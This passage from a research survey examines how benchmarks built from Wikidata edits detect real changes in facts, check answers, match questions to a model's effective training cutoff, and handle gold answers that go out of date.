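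The set includes some facts as updates from 2024 even though they did not change that year, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, the Persian mathematician and poet who died in the twelfth century, and the continent that the Russian city of Krasnodar is in. Solar eclipses were a common subject among the updates from 1 to 20 June 2024, which Thede and colleagues take as a sign of a real event. But that year's solar eclipses were in April and October, so it is more likely that somebody added or edited many eclipse entries in June.

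Thede and colleagues could find dates for the facts behind only 10,409 questions, about 2% of the total. These questions are the most useful for studying training cutoffs. Across five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy was fairly steady for facts dated from 1800 to 2022, then dropped for those dated 2023 and 2024. The models failed 82% of the questions in the full set, but that figure is a poor measure of outdated knowledge because many of the questions are obscure, such as one about the track width at a railway station in the Turkish town of Tire.

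The mixture matters less for the benchmark's main purpose, which is to test ways of adding facts to a finished model. A model that never learned about Khayyám's advisor needs the update whether or not the fact is new. The set's size also helped reveal a failure that a test of single edits could easily miss. ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT, three methods that change selected weights in the model, lost accuracy rapidly within the first few hundred updates.

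### The cost of requiring dates

Requiring a start date would have removed Khayyám's advisor, but also many real changes. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted 1.62 billion statements in a snapshot from January 2025. Only about 20% had any qualifiers, and many qualifiers aren't dates. More than half of the qualified statements give an author's position in a list of authors or name the filter used to measure a star's brightness.

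Some facts, such as a person's birthplace, never change and don't need a start date. *Time in a Box* (2021) looked more directly at facts that do depend on time. It classed 85.1% of a sample of 1.66 million Wikidata statements as temporal, and 56.2% of those had no information on when they were valid. A benchmark builder who required dates would lose more than half of the temporal facts in such a sample. The loss is probably smaller for football clubs and public offices, where dates are normally recorded, than for many other relations.

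Missing or imprecise dates can also cause errors. *WikiFactDiff* treats a fact without an end time as still true, which is reasonable for a serving prime minister but wrong for a chief executive whose departure nobody recorded. If an entry gave only 2023 as the date of Messi's move, a program could not tell whether he moved before or after a cutoff in May of that year. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tolerates a mismatch of up to 60 days between consecutive facts, but notes that this cannot fill in missing dates.

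No method can find a change in Wikidata that editors haven't recorded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of Wikidata-based questions on obscure subjects, in which about 75% of the questions about headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, California, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A benchmark built from that entry would treat the headquarters as unchanged, marking San Jose wrong and Los Gatos right. The share of outdated answers is probably lower for well-known companies, but headquarters are still a poor choice for an automatic benchmark.

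### WikiFactDiff: subtraction checked against dates

*WikiFactDiff* compares Wikidata snapshots from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023, using dates and other rules to interpret the differences. It first removes deprecated facts and any subject or object without a Wikipedia article. For populations and similar figures, it keeps only the most recent value in each snapshot. It then groups the triples by subject and relation and labels each triple.

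Ronaldo's teams illustrate the labels. He was at Juventus on the first date but not on the second, so Juventus is "obsolete". Al Nassr, which he joined in between, is "new", and Portugal's national team is "static". If a player joins and leaves a club between the two dates, the label is "ignore", because the fact was true on neither date. If the rules cannot classify a triple, its label is "unknown", and the program discards the whole group.

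The program can find some changes even when facts lack complete dates. Some relations, such as a country's head of state, can have only one value at a time, and Wikidata's constraints identify many of them. If a new value appears for such a relation and the previous one disappears from the snapshot, the program can label the previous value obsolete even if it has no end time.

The labels within a group determine the type of update. The table gives the number of each type among the 327,688 updates.

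| Type of update | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New relation for an existing subject | A person's date of death | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| Facts about a new subject | The launch date of ChatGPT | 132,857 | 40.5% |
| Replacement of one fact by another | US head of government: Donald Trump to Joe Biden | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Expiry without a replacement | A coach leaves a team and joins no other | 2,798 | 0.9% |
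| Addition beside a fact that still holds | A new member joins an organization | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Other | Rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0.8% |

A test of stale answers needs an outdated answer and a current one in a simple form, and only the replacements, one update in ten, have both. Even Ronaldo's transfer doesn't count as a replacement, because the group includes a third triple for his place in the Portuguese team. An expired fact has an old answer but no new one, so a question about it would have to accept "none", which the usual templates don't allow.

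New relations are the largest group and the least certain. *WikiFactDiff* warns that some may be old facts that were missing from the older snapshot, such as the population of an unknown village. The rules for new subjects are stricter. ChatGPT counts as new because its entry gives a launch date of 30 November 2022. An old village would not count, even if its entry first appeared in 2022.

### EvoWiki: subtraction checked against article text

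Tang and colleagues also began by finding the differences between *EvoWiki*'s three snapshots, but they checked the facts against Wikipedia articles. Changed and new facts had to appear in the current version of an article but not in the earlier one, and unchanged facts had to appear in all three versions. The article could be about either the fact's subject or its object. The benchmark covers only people.

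This rule can use facts without dates, and it removes many entries that are new to Wikidata but already familiar from Wikipedia. If Khayyám's article had named his teacher for years, the rule would not count the fact as new. But, as with *TemporalWiki*'s filters, both sites may be late to record a change. Tang and colleagues' instructions to their annotators include the example of Ashley Neal, whose listed occupations changed from "association football player" to "driving instructor" and "YouTuber". Neal was born in December 1974, so he was 46 at the first snapshot and had almost certainly stopped playing professionally long before, which means the new entries probably did not reflect a recent change in his career.

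Tang and colleagues say that closed-book scores support the way *EvoWiki* sorts facts, because models scored much lower on changed and new facts than on unchanged ones. This support is weak for the new group, since they also report that models have difficulty with recently uploaded facts even when the facts are old. Models would therefore also score badly on a group full of obscure old facts, so a low score cannot show that the sorting worked.

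Obscurity is less likely to explain the low score of the changed group. Its questions concern people whose pages had about 42,800 views on average, compared with 16,300 for the unchanged group, though a few celebrities may account for much of that difference. The models also gave outdated answers, so they had learned some of the earlier facts.

### Which facts Wikidata favours

Wikidata as a whole is a poor sample of what people ask language models. Falquet and Aljalbout found that more than a quarter of its statements either record that one work cites another or give an author's name as plain text. Cortés and colleagues' tool lets users exclude scholarly articles and astronomical objects, because automated imports add most of these entries and editors rarely change them afterwards. *WikiFactDiff* requires entries to have a Wikipedia article, which has much the same effect.

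Population figures can make up most of the facts that change. *WikiFactDiff* has a smaller version for testing update methods, which includes only replacements and keeps one population change in fourteen. Dropping the others cut the set from 32,875 replacements to 10,412, which implies that about 24,000 of the original replacements, nearly three quarters, were populations. Population changes are a poor test of whether a model's answers are out of date. Japan's figure went from 125.96 million to 125.44 million, a difference that few users would notice and that a model could miss simply because it never stored the exact number.

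Benchmarks whose builders choose relations by hand cover a narrower range of subjects. Wu and colleagues' relations mainly concern sports, politics and entertainment. Clubs and offices suit the method because each has a short name, a start date and usually a clear predecessor. A change in medical advice or in the interpretation of a law is harder to express as one object replacing another. Such changes are therefore probably rare in these benchmarks, even though an outdated answer about a drug could do more harm than one about a footballer.

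## How do builders check that the change happened and that the answer is right?

In 2018, editors made 27 changes to the facts in Cristiano Ronaldo's Wikidata entry. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, looked at each one by hand. Only two reflected a change in the world, one of them his move from Real Madrid to Juventus. Ten were older facts that editors had added late, such as his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm. If a benchmark were built from all 27, most of its questions would be about facts that had not changed.

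### How an edit can mislead

An edit can look like a changed fact for several reasons:

- An editor corrects an old error, as with Ronaldo's height.
- An editor clarifies which person or thing an entry refers to, for example by replacing a link to the wrong one of two film directors with the same name. Renaming has a similar effect. If "UK" becomes "Britain", a program may see a new citizenship.
- A vandal enters a false value and another editor restores the old one. The history now has two changes although nothing happened, and a snapshot from the time between them contains the false value.
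- An editor adds an old fact late, as with Ronaldo's father.
- An editor enters an announced change early. If a club says in May that a player will join in July, his entry may name the new club while he still belongs to the old one.
- Several answers are right at once, and a program takes one for the replacement of another. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* gives the example of the GNOME Foundation, a software charity whose Wikidata entry lists two "current" chief executives.

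To see how common these cases are, Shrinivasan and Razniewski collected the 4,429 changes that editors made in 2020 to the entries of 2,533 Premier League footballers. They chose four relations and classified 50 changes in each by hand.

| Relation | Real change | Late entry | Correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Member of sports team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
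| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

Even for team membership, which benchmark builders often use, only about one in six changes recorded a recent transfer. Corrections are fairly easy to filter out because they edit or remove an existing value. Late entries are harder to filter out because they add a new value, as real changes do, and for teams they outnumbered real changes by almost three to one. The sample covers only footballers, so the proportions may differ for companies or governments.

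### How late do editors record a change?

A late edit can also make a real change that happened before a model's cutoff appear to have happened after it. If a company replaced its chief executive in March and an editor recorded this in October, a benchmark that uses revision dates would treat the change as unknown to a model with a June cutoff.

*How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015) compared articles in *The New York Times* from 2001 to 2007 with Wikipedia's revision history. It measured the time from a subject's first mention in the newspaper to the creation of its Wikipedia page. Pages about events usually followed quickly. The English page on the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake, an example the paper takes from earlier research, appeared in less than an hour. Pages about people were often much slower, and almost 37% were created more than a year after the first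 mention.

These figures are poor evidence of how quickly editors update changed facts. Wikipedia was new at the time, and a passing mention in a newspaper doesn't justify an article about someone. More importantly, creating a page differs from updating a fact on an existing one. There are only scattered examples of how long updates take. Wikipedia named Michel Barnier as France's prime minister within ten days of his appointment, but Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in the wrong city years after it moved. The delay probably depends on how many editors follow a page, so builders can't just wait a fixed number of weeks for updates.

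### What went wrong when a benchmark counted edits

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, studied whether a model accepts a document that contradicts its memory, and whether it does so less readily for facts that change over time. They used the number of Wikidata edits to separate changing facts from stable ones. A fact counted as "temporal" if editors had changed the value for its subject and relation more than once. They compared 2,495 temporal facts with 2,500 "static" facts that had no edits.

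For each fact, Marjanović and colleagues took a passage from Wikipedia and replaced the right answer with a similar but wrong one. They then measured how far the passage shifted the model's answers, using a measure they call the coherent persuasion score. To compute it, they sampled several answers with the passage and several without it, grouped answers that mean the same thing, and averaged the distance between the groups' probability distributions. Scores were lower for temporal facts, and they concluded that supplying documents would work worst for the facts that most often need updating.

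Shrinivasan and Razniewski had already found that edit counts are a poor indicator of real change. They tested several ways of identifying which relations change over time and scored each by F1. Edit counts scored 0 for footballers and at most 0.48 for any of the five groups they tried, which included politicians and companies. Counting a relation's values in the current snapshot scored 0.88 for footballers.

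Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about updating in *MULAN*. They chose changing facts by the type of relation, using 13 relations that change over time and 22 that don't. Twelve of the stable relations have a single answer, such as a country's capital, and ten have several, such as the countries it borders. They prompted the model to imagine that a fact it had memorized was different, then asked for the fact. An update succeeded if the model gave the replacement exactly. With Llama-2, 72.5% of updates to changing facts succeeded, compared with 56.6% of updates to stable facts with one answer. Five of the six models showed the same pattern.

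In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) first repeated both studies and confirmed each result on that study's own data. They then ran each study's test on the other's facts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 Chat, which they ran on all four combinations of test and facts. In both tests, a higher score means the model gave way more easily. The stable facts from *MULAN* are those with one answer.

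| Facts from | Test | Stable facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *DYNAMICQA* | Coherent persuasion | 6.856 | 6.612 |
| *DYNAMICQA* | Update success | 0.443 | 0.266 |
| *MULAN* | Coherent persuasion | 5.952 | 7.121 |
| *MULAN* | Update success | 0.387 | 0.524 |

For this model, changing facts are harder to update than other facts when the facts come from *DYNAMICQA* and easier when they come from *MULAN*, whichever test is used. Results for the other models mostly fit this pattern. All three models given the persuasion test on *MULAN*'s facts shifted more on changing facts, and three of the four given the update test on *DYNAMICQA*'s facts did worse on changing facts. The fourth scored almost the same on both groups.

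Dey and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the edit counts. *DYNAMICQA* uses the same 16 relations for both groups, and some of them, such as a film's director, don't change. When editors alter a director's name, they are often clarifying which person the entry means. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of 2, the lowest that qualified, and a count that low may reflect only a correction or a synonym. Marjanović and colleagues describe a quality check for the disputed facts in their dataset but none for the temporal facts, and nobody has counted how many of the 2,495 really changed.

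*MULAN*'s result is also uncertain. Its two groups use different relations, so the type of question may explain part of the gap. Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on *MULAN*'s facts. Only the middle one updated changing facts more easily, with a success rate of 0.474 against 0.377. The smallest and largest showed practically no difference. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether documents reliably override outdated memories.

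They also corrected an error in *DYNAMICQA*'s scoring code. When a model answered without a passage, the code compared its answer with both the true answer and the false substitute, which the model had not seen, and averaged the two results. It should have used only the true answer. After the correction, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy rose from about 13% to 23.0% on static facts and from about 10% to 17.7% on temporal ones. Across the three models, the corrected scores were 67% to 84% higher than the published ones. The models still did better on static facts than on temporal ones, so the main comparison did not change.

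### Rules on dates and uniqueness

Builders can check a candidate fact in five main ways. From weakest to strongest, these are rules on dates and uniqueness, agreement between Wikidata and article text, a second independent source, official records, and an audit by people.

A simple date rule removes most false changes. Shrinivasan and Razniewski tested one on their 200 hand-labelled changes, counting a change as real if the new value had a date within the period. Of the changes this rule selected, 83% were real, and it found 87% of all the real ones. Both figures were 100% for team membership. A rule that accepted any new value added to an existing list was right only 23% of the time. But the sample contained only about 17 real changes, eight or nine of them to teams, so the perfect score for teams doesn't show that the date rule never fails.

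The rule also misses real changes that have no recorded dates. In *Tracing Organisation Evolution in Wikidata*, van Erp, Zhu and Provatorova found a start time on only 4.7% of Wikidata's statements about businesses and an end time on 2.6%.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* has unusually detailed rules. It covers five kinds of office: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. A program sorts the holders of each office by start date and treats each consecutive pair as a possible change. The table shows the main rules for accepting a pair.

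| Rule | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The old term ends within 60 days of the start of the new one | Long vacancies, long overlaps and terms with missing dates |
| The old holder served at least 180 days | People whose names had little time to enter training text |
| The two holders are different people | Reappointments, such as Stephen Harper's successive terms as Canada's prime minister |
| The office has one holder at a time | Offices that people share |
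| Both people have an English name in Wikidata | Answers that consist only of an identification number |

The change must also fall between 2010 and 2024, and the program drops duplicates. It accepted 8,746 changes, only 208 of which were changes of chief executive. The researchers later recalculated the dates and other values for every record and found no violations. This confirms that the program applied its rules correctly, but not that the editors had entered the right dates. The paper calls a record "verified" if it passed the automatic rules, with no check by hand required.

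Wrong entries can satisfy such rules. Wikidata lists a single chief executive for the British shoe company Clarks from 1889 to 1942, but van Erp and colleagues point out that several members of the Clark family ran it together during that time. The entry has the neat sequence of terms that the rules require, although that change is too old for this benchmark. The rule on minimum service also applies only to the outgoing holder. If a long-serving chief executive resigns and a caretaker takes over for a month, the listed rules seem to allow the caretaker as the new answer, though the paper says it rejects interim holders.

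*LiveSearchBench*'s requirement that a query return exactly one answer gives similar protection against shared offices, but it too depends on what editors have entered.

A vandal can enter a false name with a plausible date, and none of these rules is designed to catch that. To detect vandalism, a builder can check what happened to the edit afterwards. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) uses three signs of a poor statement: editors later removed it, they marked it as deprecated, or it breaks one of Wikidata's own constraints. The tool that Cortés and colleagues built records the editor, time and comment for each change, along with any sources added or removed. A program could use this record to accept a new value only if it had survived for several weeks.

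For their disputed facts, Marjanović and colleagues used a cruder filter that dropped a pair of edits if either editor was anonymous. This removes honest anonymous edits and keeps vandalism by people with accounts.

### Article text and outside sources

A builder can next check whether Wikipedia's text agrees with Wikidata, as *TemporalWiki* and *EvoWiki* do. Agreement makes a typing error or a stray edit less likely, but editors can copy a mistake from one site to the other. If the two disagree, the change may still have happened, because a Wikipedia summary can leave out something like a new job. *AKEW* paired changed facts with the summaries of Wikipedia articles, and notes that a summary usually describes the change but may not.

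A source with its own staff and methods is more useful, because it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. *ViAdminShift* requires agreement with a second source, and Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a second source to correct the data in *EvolveBench*. They had trouble with the dates of athletes' careers in Wikidata, especially for footballers on loan. A player on loan plays for one club while under contract to another, so his entry may show two clubs at once or a series of departures and returns. Zhu and colleagues replaced these career dates with information from Sofascore, a sports statistics service. They updated other outdated entries by hand from Wikipedia, up to 31 December 2024.

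Small benchmarks are easier to repair by hand. *EvolveBench* has 1,640 questions about 47 countries, 36 companies, 27 athletes and 22 organizations. It tests recall of facts from particular dates and other skills, such as putting events in order and refusing questions about impossible dates. Averaged across these very different tasks, GPT-4o scored highest of the 15 models tested, with 79.36 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-70B scored highest among open models, with 72.47. When the question gave a specific date and no document, GPT-4o recalled 71.95% of the answers and Llama-3.1-70B recalled 67.28%.

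When questions gave the start and end of a term, models averaged about 80 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on other organizations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources contain less dated information about companies and transfers than about heads of state. This seems plausible, but it would also make the answers hardest to check where models score worst. Without the repairs, some errors in footballers' recorded dates would have counted as mistakes by the models.

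Even careful checks can fail to catch a change that was recorded too early. An illustration of the benchmark's method gives Donald Trump as the current president of the United States, with a passage about his election on 5 November 2024, but Joe Biden was still president on the benchmark's closing date of 31 December. The dataset itself may not contain this error, but the illustration shows how easily an election can be mistaken for the start of a term.

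Builders can confirm a change with official records, because these come from the body that made or registered it. For example, transaction notices can confirm Jordan Harris's moves between ice hockey teams, and company filings and government gazettes could confirm changes of executives and ministers. These records often also give the exact date, but finding them takes work.

### What a human audit can catch

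A person can notice problems that no one wrote a rule for, such as a question that names the wrong company or someone who took a new job without leaving the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* includes a guide for auditing 200 of its records. Auditors judge whether the subject is the intended one, whether the old answer was valid before the change and the new answer after it, whether the new holder replaced the old one, and whether the question makes sense. They can mark a record as valid, invalid or uncertain.

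Under this guide, auditors give a supporting web address or the ID of a Wikidata statement. An auditor who relies on the Wikidata statement can find mistakes in the program but would probably repeat any mistake in Wikidata itself, so the audit is strongest if auditors have to find evidence outside Wikidata.

### One change, checked five ways

One of the 8,746 accepted changes concerns the German telecoms company Deutsche Telekom, where Timotheus Höttges succeeded René Obermann as chief executive. A full check would go as follows:

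1. Apply the rules to the Wikidata entry. Obermann's term ends on 31 December 2013 and Höttges's begins on 1 January 2014, a gap of one day. Obermann had served 2,604 days, and the two are different people, so the change passes.
2. Compare Wikipedia revisions from before and after the change. The program must look for Höttges as chief executive, and not just for his name. He was already the company's finance chief, and it had announced his promotion in December 2012. *TACTICAL*'s rule that the earlier revision must contain no sign of the new answer could therefore reject this real change.
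3. Find a news report from January 2014 or later. A report from 2012 would confirm the plan, but not that Höttges took over.
4. Confirm the date in the company's annual report or the German commercial register.
5. Have a person read the finished question and the evidence. The auditor should make sure that the question refers to the parent company and not to a subsidiary such as T-Mobile US, and that only one person held the post.

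*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* required only the first step, which is reasonable for a set of several thousand facts. The Telekom example is correct, but the researchers cannot tell from that step alone how many of the other records are wrong.

### Which error rates are known?

Few builders have measured how often their final set contains a false change. The table compares what people have checked.

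| Work | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinivasan and Razniewski | 200 Wikidata changes before filtering | 9% were real changes |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (*TACTICAL*) | 100 pairs of revisions labelled as changed | 89% had the right label |
| Ouyang and colleagues (*HoH*) | 500 questions from edited sentences | 99.2% of answers were accurate |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Disputed facts only | No error rate for temporal facts |
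| Zhu and colleagues | Entries that needed repair | No count of errors found or remaining |
| *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* | Sample of 200 chosen, audit unfinished | No error rate yet |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 9% is for raw edits, which a careful builder would filter before use. The 99.2% for *HoH* shows that its answers were accurate, but an answer can match an edited sentence even if the edit only corrected an old mistake and the fact itself never changed. *TACTICAL*'s 89% comes closest to measuring false changes in a finished set, though its reviewers judged whether the label suited a pair of texts and did not look for official records. On disputed facts, *DYNAMICQA*'s annotators had an agreement score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so a single auditor's verdict on a difficult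 item may not be reliable.

Even a modest error rate in a benchmark can distort its measure of stale answers. Suppose that 11% of the changes it records never happened, and that the answer marked as outdated is still right in all of those cases. If a model gives that answer to half of these questions, its correct answers are counted as stale and raise its measured rate by 5.5 percentage points. An error of that size would matter for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate on *EvoWiki* was only about 18%.

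## How is a question matched to a model's cutoff and to the day of the test?

Even if a change is real and its new answer is correct, the item may not suit a particular model or a particular day. The change must come after the model's knowledge ends, or the question tests only ordinary recall. The gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, must also still be right on the day of the test, or the scoring will mark current answers wrong. In order of time:

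model's knowledge ends < fact changes ≤ test takes place < gold answer is replaced

A question about Messi's club suits a model with a cutoff of September 2022 because he moved to Inter Miami after that date, but only if he is still at the club on the day of the test. *EvoWiki*, by Tang and colleagues, includes both conditions and treats its last snapshot as the day of the test. Other builders can move its dates to suit newer models. The right dates are hard to find because a developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and a gold answer can become outdated without anyone noticing.

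### Effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, asked whether a model's knowledge of a source really ends on the date its developer gives. They defined the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best, and estimated it for Wikipedia as follows:

1. They collected 5,000 of the most edited pages, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
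2. They measured each model's perplexity (lower means a better fit) on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The result matched the documentation for three older models, Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on page versions from about that month. The RedPajama model's training text included a snapshot from March 2023, but the model best fitted page versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's training text excluded Wikipedia's own site and came from web pages collected up to February 2023, but the model best fitted Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

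The training text of these models is public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. They searched nearly four trillion tokens for passages that closely resembled Wikipedia pages and matched each one to the most similar monthly version. Much of the old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A 2023 Common Crawl collection contains Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, some of it on other sites that had copied the articles. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs often miss copies that differ by a few words or even just spaces. In RedPajama's training text, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, far outnumbering those from the single recent snapshot.

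A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. The Pile repeats its 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times by design. When the developers trained Pythia on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web then made up more of the Wikipedia text. So the best-fitting date depends on both how often each version appears and the date of the newest one.

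The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, so it can't be used on many commercial models. It also measures the model's fit to the opening text of thousands of pages, most of them unrelated to any one changed fact, so a model that best fits the Wikipedia of 2019 may still know about a famous resignation in 2022.

An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does little harm to a test of stale answers, because a change after the stated cutoff is still new to the model. It may explain why some answers were already out of date at the stated cutoff, as when a model whose training text ends in 2022 names Barcelona as Messi's club. Training on text written after the stated cutoff is a more serious problem.

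### Several breaks in one model

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about events from 2021 to 2025 in order of date and looked for the point where the right answers stopped. This method also works on commercial models. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They rejected questions a model could answer without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. A suitable question might be when a particular actor died.

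The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the gold answer. An algorithm called PELT then divided the sequence of scores into stretches with different averages, penalizing each division so that it added one only where the scores shifted clearly. Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals separately, because a developer may train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data covered them.

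Many models had more than one break. The table compares some of these with the cutoffs that developers declared.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
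| Gemma-3-4B | August 2024 | January 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1% over the same periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop in score may mark the end of an initial phase of training, after which the developer added a smaller amount of newer text.

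There is reason to doubt that explanation. In the full results, eleven models from nine developers have a break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used the same web text, which covered later events less fully. The last break is better evidence of when a model's knowledge ends, because it varies between models and often falls within a few months of the declared cutoff.

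Even the last break depends on a model's recall. The two Gemma models share a developer and a declared cutoff, but the smaller one's knowledge appears to end four months earlier. It averaged only 0.36 before its break. People keep writing about an event for years, so training text probably contains little about the final months before a cutoff, and a small model may learn almost nothing about them. The same could be true of GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 0.72 before its break. Its developer may have stated the cutoff correctly even though the model's recall drops most of a year earlier.

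GPT-3.5 Turbo has the opposite problem, a second break seven months after its declared cutoff. If that break reflects later training text, the model's training data could cover a change from December 2021. A careful benchmark builder would therefore use the later of the declared cutoff and the last break. Asking the model for its cutoff is no substitute, because GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is almost three years too early.

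According to its public leaderboard, *LLMLagBench*, from the research group PELCRA, has questions covering January 2021 to October 2025, so it can't find where knowledge ends for models with cutoffs in 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark builder can avoid estimating a general cutoff by testing whether each model knows about the change itself, as *ViAdminShift* does for Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces.

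### Changes announced in advance

A model's training data can include news of a change before the change takes effect. The baseball player Juan Soto left the New York Yankees for the New York Mets, and his first season with the Mets was 2025. If his entry gives 2025 as the start date, a benchmark of changes from that year would include the move. But Associated Press' *Juan Soto and the New York Mets have agreed* (2024) reported the deal on 8 December 2024, and Blum's *Juan Soto gets free luxury suite and up to 4 premium tickets* (2024) reported that it became final on 11 December.

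If a model's training text ends on 31 December 2024, it may well include this news, so the answer "the Mets" is neither a lucky guess nor a sign that text from 2025 got into the training. A model that answers "the Yankees" may have been trained on the new fact and failed to use it. Claude Sonnet 4 is a borderline case because its last break is dated 16 December 2024, only eight days after the first report.

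Wu and colleagues select facts by start date, assuming that a model can't know about a change that took effect after its cutoff. That assumption is reasonable for a sudden death or an unexpected dismissal, but often wrong for transfers, elections and planned successions. Their rule would treat Deutsche Telekom's change of chief executive in January 2014 as unknown to a model with a mid-2013 cutoff, although the company had announced it in December 2012.

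A model can also have partial knowledge of a change that was announced before its cutoff but took effect afterwards. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a new map of provinces on 12 June 2025, and the new units began operating on 1 July. *ViAdminShift* points out that if a model's training text ends between those dates, it may cover the main fact of the reform but not the details.

The safest rule is to require that the first public report of a change, not just its start date, come after the cutoff. Requiring a fixed margin between the cutoff and the start date takes less work than finding that report for each item, but no single margin suits every kind of change. A three-month margin would have been enough to exclude Soto's move for a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024, but not the succession at Deutsche Telekom for one with a cutoff in mid-2013. *evolveQA* (2025) adjusts the right answer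 to each model's cutoff instead of using one set of answers for all models.

### When the gold answer expires

A dataset called SelfAware, released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that answers "India" is right but is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in five popular benchmarks. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

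They first had a language model pick out the questions whose answers can change, about 1,900 in total. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program looked up the current answers, starting with Wikipedia and searching the wider web when that was not enough. For each question *i*, they compared the benchmark's gold answer yᵢ, the current answer yᵢ\*, and the model's answer ŷᵢ. In the formulas below, N is the number of time-sensitive questions, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

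- Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ\*]. This is the share of gold answers that differ from the current answer.
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ\* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]. This is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ\*] − 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]). This is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the gold answers.

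Answering "India" to the population question increases both the misleading rate and the gap, while answering "China" reduces the gap. The question increases the drift score regardless of the model's answer. The table gives the main results, including the lowest and highest misleading rates among the eight models.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate |
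|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

Because of outdated answer keys, the benchmarks marked a correct current answer wrong on 7.6% to 24.1% of time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks, probably because more of its answers were current and so conflicted with the old keys.

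The effect on an overall score is much smaller, because most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive. For GPT-4o-mini, it is about 0.4 percentage points on TriviaQA, 2.5 on Natural Questions and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. A benchmark made entirely of changed facts has no stable questions to dilute the error.

The drift scores probably overstate how many answers changed. The program counted any mismatch as drift, even when the gold answer had always been wrong. People who checked 105 of the looked-up answers found about 10% of them inaccurate. The 63.8% drift reported for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also conflicts with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. That includes 17.1% of the questions where the gold answer was different, which leaves 60.7% where the current and gold answers were the same. At most 39.3%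 of the answers could therefore have drifted.

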